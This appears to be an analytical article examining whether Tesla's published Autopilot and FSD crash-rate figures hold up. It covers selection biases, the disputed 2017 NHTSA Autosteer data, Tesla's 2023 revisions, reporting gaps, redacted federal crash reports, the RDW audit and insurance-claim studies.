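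Comparing crash rates on the same stretch of highway can still favor Autopilot. Goodall notes that drivers often turn it off to change lanes or prepare to exit, both of which carry a higher risk of crashing. Autopilot's crash rate would then mostly reflect steady driving within a lane, while the rate for manual driving would include more of the riskier maneuvers.

The drivers may differ as well. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, safer drivers who live in wealthier areas with better roads. Tesla does not adjust its dashboard figures for age, income or location. It also limits the FSD group, but not the manual group, to cars with its newest hardware.

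In Tesla's own data, risk varies widely within a road type. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 45% fewer major collisions per mile on European highways than on North American ones. That difference is as large as FSD's advantage on North American highways, although neither group was using FSD. On the other three types of road, the European rate is 38% to 45% lower. Controlling for road type can therefore still leave large differences in traffic, driving habits and road design.

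These differences could explain all of FSD's standardized advantage only if manual miles were about 1.9 times as risky as FSD miles on the same types of road, which is slightly more than the gap between the two continents. Drivers within North America probably don't differ that much in which trips they use FSD for, so easier miles seem more likely to explain part of the advantage than all of it. Nobody can tell how large that part is without data on weather, traffic and drivers.

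Some biases could also make FSD look less safe than it is. Tired drivers may be more likely to turn it on, and Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on it. Commuters may use it in congested traffic, where Goodall notes that cars may crash more often per mile.

Researchers can avoid choosing which miles to count by comparing all the driving of cars that have a driver-assistance system with all the driving of similar cars that lack one. Lennox and colleagues summarize several such studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyzes insurance claims. Its 2017 study of Teslas found a statistically significant reduction in at least one type of claim for cars equipped with Autopilot. This comparison includes the difficult miles that people drive manually, but it cannot measure how often they used Autopilot, and the owners of the two groups of cars may still differ.

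A study of Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, compared crashes with the system on and off, counting only roads where drivers could use it. This is a fairer comparison than one across all roads, but the study had eight relevant crashes and found no statistically significant difference.

### The driver and the system together

Even if Tesla's statistics were perfectly corrected for differences in roads, weather and drivers, they would still measure FSD with a person supervising it. When FSD makes a mistake and the driver brakes in time, the statistics record no collision. FSD can also avoid a crash that a distracted driver would have had. The statistics therefore cannot show how safely the car would drive without supervision.

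In its European filing, Tesla attributes FSD's collision rates to a combination of the driving system, the driver's ability to take over, driver education, and the cameras and sensors that monitor attention. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs maneuvers would overlook the other parts of the design.

Tesla's tests in six European cities give some idea of how much the driver contributes to safety. Trained safety drivers supervised FSD on routes that Tesla had chosen for their difficulty and had not used to train the system. A test counted as a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. FSD passed 99.2% of tests at intersections, 97.5% at traffic lights and 92.9% at stop signs.

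Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 of these tests. However, its tables list about 2,270 failures over 611 drives, or nearly four per drive, although one intervention could account for more than one failure. Most of the drives lasted around an hour or more. Most of the failures might never have led to a crash, but they show that the supervised system's safety record includes substantial human correction.

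Supervision may also become less reliable as drivers get used to the system. Lennox and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. In one study, drivers directed 64% of their glances at the road ahead while using a Level 2 system, compared with 76% when driving manually. In another, drivers using similar technology kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time, about the same as when driving manually.

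Tesla reports that its monitoring system detected one-third as many fatigue events per highway mile among drivers using FSD as among those driving manually. The same selection problem applies, because drivers may use FSD on different trips or at different times of day. Crash rates do include the effects of inattention, since a crash that a distracted driver fails to prevent while using FSD is counted as an FSD crash.

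## Can anyone outside Tesla check the figures?

The comparisons so far assume that Tesla's counts of crashes and miles are correct. Outsiders once obtained the records behind a prominent Autopilot statistic, and the records did not support it.

In January 2017 NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The agency relied on mileage and airbag data from Tesla that it did not publish. Quality Control Systems Corp. says in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) that it requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June, after NHTSA failed to send a promised answer. NHTSA disclosed only after the lawsuit that it had refused the request, saying that release was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". Quality Control Systems received the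 data in November 2018, 641 days after asking for it.

The data covered 43,781 cars. They had 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. But Tesla had not given the exact mileage at installation for most of the cars. For 14,260 of them, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but none of the miles driven before it, which inflated the "before" crash rate. Another 8,881 cars had a combined gap of about 59 million miles that could have been driven before or after installation. Depending on how those miles are divided, the crash rate in that group fell by as much as 77% or rose by as much as 61%.

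Exact mileage was available for only 5,714 cars, and their crash rate rose by 59%. That result rests on 96 crashes, and Quality Control Systems Corp. itself doubted the accuracy of the records, so the data give little support to a claim in either direction. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

### The revision of January 2023

In January 2023, Tesla merged its two categories of manual driving and revised its past figures. It explained that it had found events in which no restraint deployed, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. According to Goodall, the revisions lowered Autopilot's reported crash rate by 3.6% on average, with changes in single quarters ranging from a 10.8% decrease to a 12.7% increase.

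The manual figures are harder to understand. A merged crash rate is an average of the two old rates, weighted by miles, so it should lie between them unless the underlying records change. Goodall found that the merged rate was higher than both old rates in 8 of the 11 quarters that had both. In six of those eight quarters it was higher by less than 2%, which the removal of duplicated miles could explain. But in the third quarter of 2019, the old rates were 37.0 and 54.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the merged rate was 64.1.

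In the other three quarters, the merged rate is very close to the old rate for driving without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 with the features and 102.2 without them, and the merged rate was 101.6. Taken at face value, this means that about 99% of manual miles were driven without the features. The most even split was in the first quarter of 2020, when that share was 86%. Goodall's two papers list the active-safety rates for the first two quarters of 2020 in opposite order, but swapping them lowers the share only to about 80%.

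Such shares are implausible because Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. A driver can turn it off only through a menu while parked, and has to do it again on the next drive. In a study of 659 cars of various makes that came in for service, 93% had their front crash prevention switched on, even though those cars kept the driver's setting from one drive to the next.

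Goodall considers three explanations:

- Tesla may have counted driving as "with active safety features" only when every feature was running. He rejects this one, because some features work only below 10 miles per hour and others only above 40.
- Tesla may have used another rule, such as requiring a minimum number of features or treating older cars and software differently.
- Tesla may have left some crashes and miles with active safety features out of the merged category. The old rate with the features varied less from quarter to quarter, as one would expect if it came from the larger group.

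The published averages are not enough to determine which of the last two is right, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal. In the original figures for the first quarter of 2021, manual driving with active safety features had 2.0 times Autopilot's crash rate. In the revised figures for the same quarter, manual driving as a whole had 4.7 times Autopilot's rate.

### Two Tesla figures for the same quarters

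The dashboard that Tesla prepared for European regulators gives major collisions and miles for each quarter, which allows a further check. Its two manual categories combined should roughly match the figure for Teslas without Autopilot in the old quarterly reports. The last column below is calculated from the dashboard's North American counts.

| Quarter | Miles per crash without Autopilot, quarterly report | Miles per major collision in manual driving, dashboard |
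|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 955,000 | 1.68 million |
| Q2 2024 | 1.45 million | 2.02 million |
| Q1 2025 | 1.51 million | 1.85 million |
| Q2 2025 | 963,000 | 2.04 million |
| Q3 2025 | 993,000 | 2.05 million |

In the last two quarters, the old reports show a crash rate for manual driving about twice as high as the dashboard does. The old reports also show large swings that don't appear on the dashboard, which suggests that the swings came from how Tesla recorded or processed the data rather than from changes in driving.

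The series may cover different territory or treat doubtful records differently. The dashboard has no category for Autopilot, so its manual group might include Autopilot miles, which would improve the group's average. That alone cannot explain the gap, because Autopilot's share of the group's miles would have had to rise from 23% in the first quarter of 2025 to 61% in the third.

If the dashboard is right, the old reports greatly overstated Autopilot's advantage over other Teslas. In the third quarter of 2025, Teslas on Autopilot would have driven 3.1 times as many miles per crash as other Teslas, instead of 6.4 times, before any correction for road type.

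### Crashes that Tesla may not count

A Tesla reports a crash over the mobile network, so the report can fail to get through if there is no signal or the impact damages the antenna. NHTSA wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the document that closed its main Autopilot investigation, that these gaps "create uncertainty" about Autopilot's actual crash rate. The agency had found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla was not automatically notified about, and it concluded that Tesla did not know about every severe one.

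Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla reported receiving no data because of catastrophic damage. He also cites the Benavides lawsuit, in which he says Tesla denied having a crash report that it had received.

Missing crashes distort the comparison within Tesla's fleet only if they are more common in one group. This is possible, since FSD drivers drive more of their miles on highways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. But Tesla would have to miss nearly half of FSD's major collisions, and none in manual driving, to erase the 1.9-fold advantage that remains after standardizing for road type. Lost signals are unlikely to hide that many. Missing crashes matter far more for deaths, because a few could change the result, but Tesla publishes no separate death rate.

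NHTSA also noted that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which a restraint deploys, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla's newer figures for minor collisions partly fill this gap by including impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 kilometers per hour within 150 milliseconds.

### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla's five-second rule is much narrower than the federal reporting rule, which covers the 30 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving.

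NHTSA's Autopilot investigation identified 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while turning the wheel. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later, so a five-second rule would miss at most 12 of the 55, or 22%.

Those crashes all followed a disengagement, so the share missed among all FSD crashes should be smaller. Even if Tesla's rule missed 22% of all major FSD collisions, the standardized advantage would fall from about 1.9 times to 1.5. Moving the missed crashes out of the manual group would barely change the manual rate, because that group has more than thirty times as many collisions.

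A longer window would include some crashes that have nothing to do with FSD, since a car at 65 miles per hour travels more than half a mile in the 30 seconds after a handover. That window makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, because the regulator can investigate the crashes and discard irrelevant ones. For a crash rate, it would be best for Tesla to publish the count under both rules, which it has the data to do.

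### Late reports and missing labels

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) also opened an inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked Tesla about several steps where crash reporting could have failed: outages in Tesla's databases, faulty communication modules in the cars, and a store of older data that Tesla's systems had not searched properly for reportable crashes. It asked Tesla to confirm that it had finished reviewing that data. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been in the news.

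Tesla answered in November 2025, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the answer secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that these parts would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand.

A separate investigation concerns FSD in glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. It includes a fatal crash in November 2023 that Tesla did not report to NHTSA until June 2024. NHTSA wrote in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla had described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented the company from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believed this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it studied.

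Neither investigation shows that the published crash rates are wrong. Tesla may have counted a crash in its statistics on time even if it reported the crash late to federal regulators, and it can correct past figures. But an FSD crash mislabeled as manual distorts the comparison more than a missing one, because it lowers FSD's count and also raises the manual count.

### What the federal crash reports leave out

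Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed a tow. But companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. IIHS researchers had the same problem with driverless cars and could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily discloses its mileage.

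The number of crash reports is a poor substitute for a crash rate. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total, but acknowledges that Tesla probably also has the most miles with driver assistance. Tesla also receives crash data directly from its cars, while NHTSA found that most other makers of Level 2 systems rely mainly on customers' claims. The agency said this difference does not fully explain Tesla's larger numbers.

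Tesla's crash reports also contain little that an outsider can check. According to Lambert, Tesla has blacked out the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions. Tesla's reports still show the place, time, vehicle and speed, which Lambert uses to match fatal crashes to local news stories.

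Full reports would let researchers check individual crashes against police records and see which software was running, though they would not supply the missing mileage. Tesla classifies the details as confidential business information. That claim is weak for basic crash descriptions, since Tesla's competitors publish theirs.

In their June 2026 letter, published by Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose miles traveled, crash severity, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the supporting data. They asked about the five-second window, the lost transmissions and the redactions as well, and set a deadline of July 6, 2026.

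NHTSA has described its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That description is fair, so outsiders cannot use the main federal source of crash reports to confirm or refute Tesla's rates.

### The counts Tesla now publishes, and the Dutch audit

Tesla has become much more open since it replaced the old Autopilot reports. Readers can use the counts in its European dashboard to repeat the calculations and find oddities.

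In manual driving with active safety features on North American highways, the rate of major collisions rose from 0.19 per million miles in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.27 in October, an increase of 44%. The rate on other roads rose by 8%. Chance cannot explain such a large increase on highways with 340 collisions in the month, but bad weather or a change in recording might. The effect on Tesla's results is modest. If the third-quarter rate were used as the baseline for the whole period, FSD's rate of major collisions on highways would be 38% lower than in manual driving, instead of 45% lower.

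Tesla also says it froze the collision data in October 2025 for an audit "conducted in collaboration with RDW" that took several months. The audit included checking whether FSD or a person was driving, removing duplicate collisions, and comparing the collisions with records the cars had transmitted.

If RDW tested these steps thoroughly, the audit resolves some of the most serious doubts about the data, including mislabeled crashes and the double counting that Tesla admitted in 2023. It is better evidence than a company's unaudited figures, because RDW could have refused to approve FSD. But the description of the audit comes from Tesla and omits how many records RDW examined and how many errors it found.

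Auditors also cannot find crashes whose records never reached Tesla by comparing collisions with transmitted records. They would need an outside source, such as police reports or insurance claims. The audit covered only collisions from January to October of 2024 and 2025, so it does not verify the old Autopilot series or Tesla's later updates.

RDW approved FSD and is now seeking clearance for it across the European Union, as Carscoops reports in *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. The Swedish Transport Agency, which must form its own view, has said it will "look behind headline figures".

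### What insurers' records show

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on Tesla's data. Owners who want repairs covered will file claims whether or not the car's antenna survived the crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, used such claims in a 2018 study of the Tesla Model S. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems Corp., cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, a statistically significant difference. The study found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

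The 13% applies to all driving in those cars, including the miles without Autopilot. If Autopilot drove a third of the miles and caused the whole reduction, and claims were otherwise equally common on all miles, then claims during the Autopilot miles would have fallen by about 40%. The result is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, but equally with a small one, because owners who bought Autopilot may have been more careful drivers or driven on safer roads. Injury claims showed no clear effect, which gives little support to the idea that Autopilot makes driving much safer, though injuries are rarer and a real effect would be harder to detect.

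The study also predates FSD. Koopman reports that IIHS regards Level 2 systems in general as conveniences, not safety features, and IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising them can make drivers less attentive. An insurer could test FSD more directly by comparing the same owners' claims per mile before and after they subscribed, using the total miles on their odometers.
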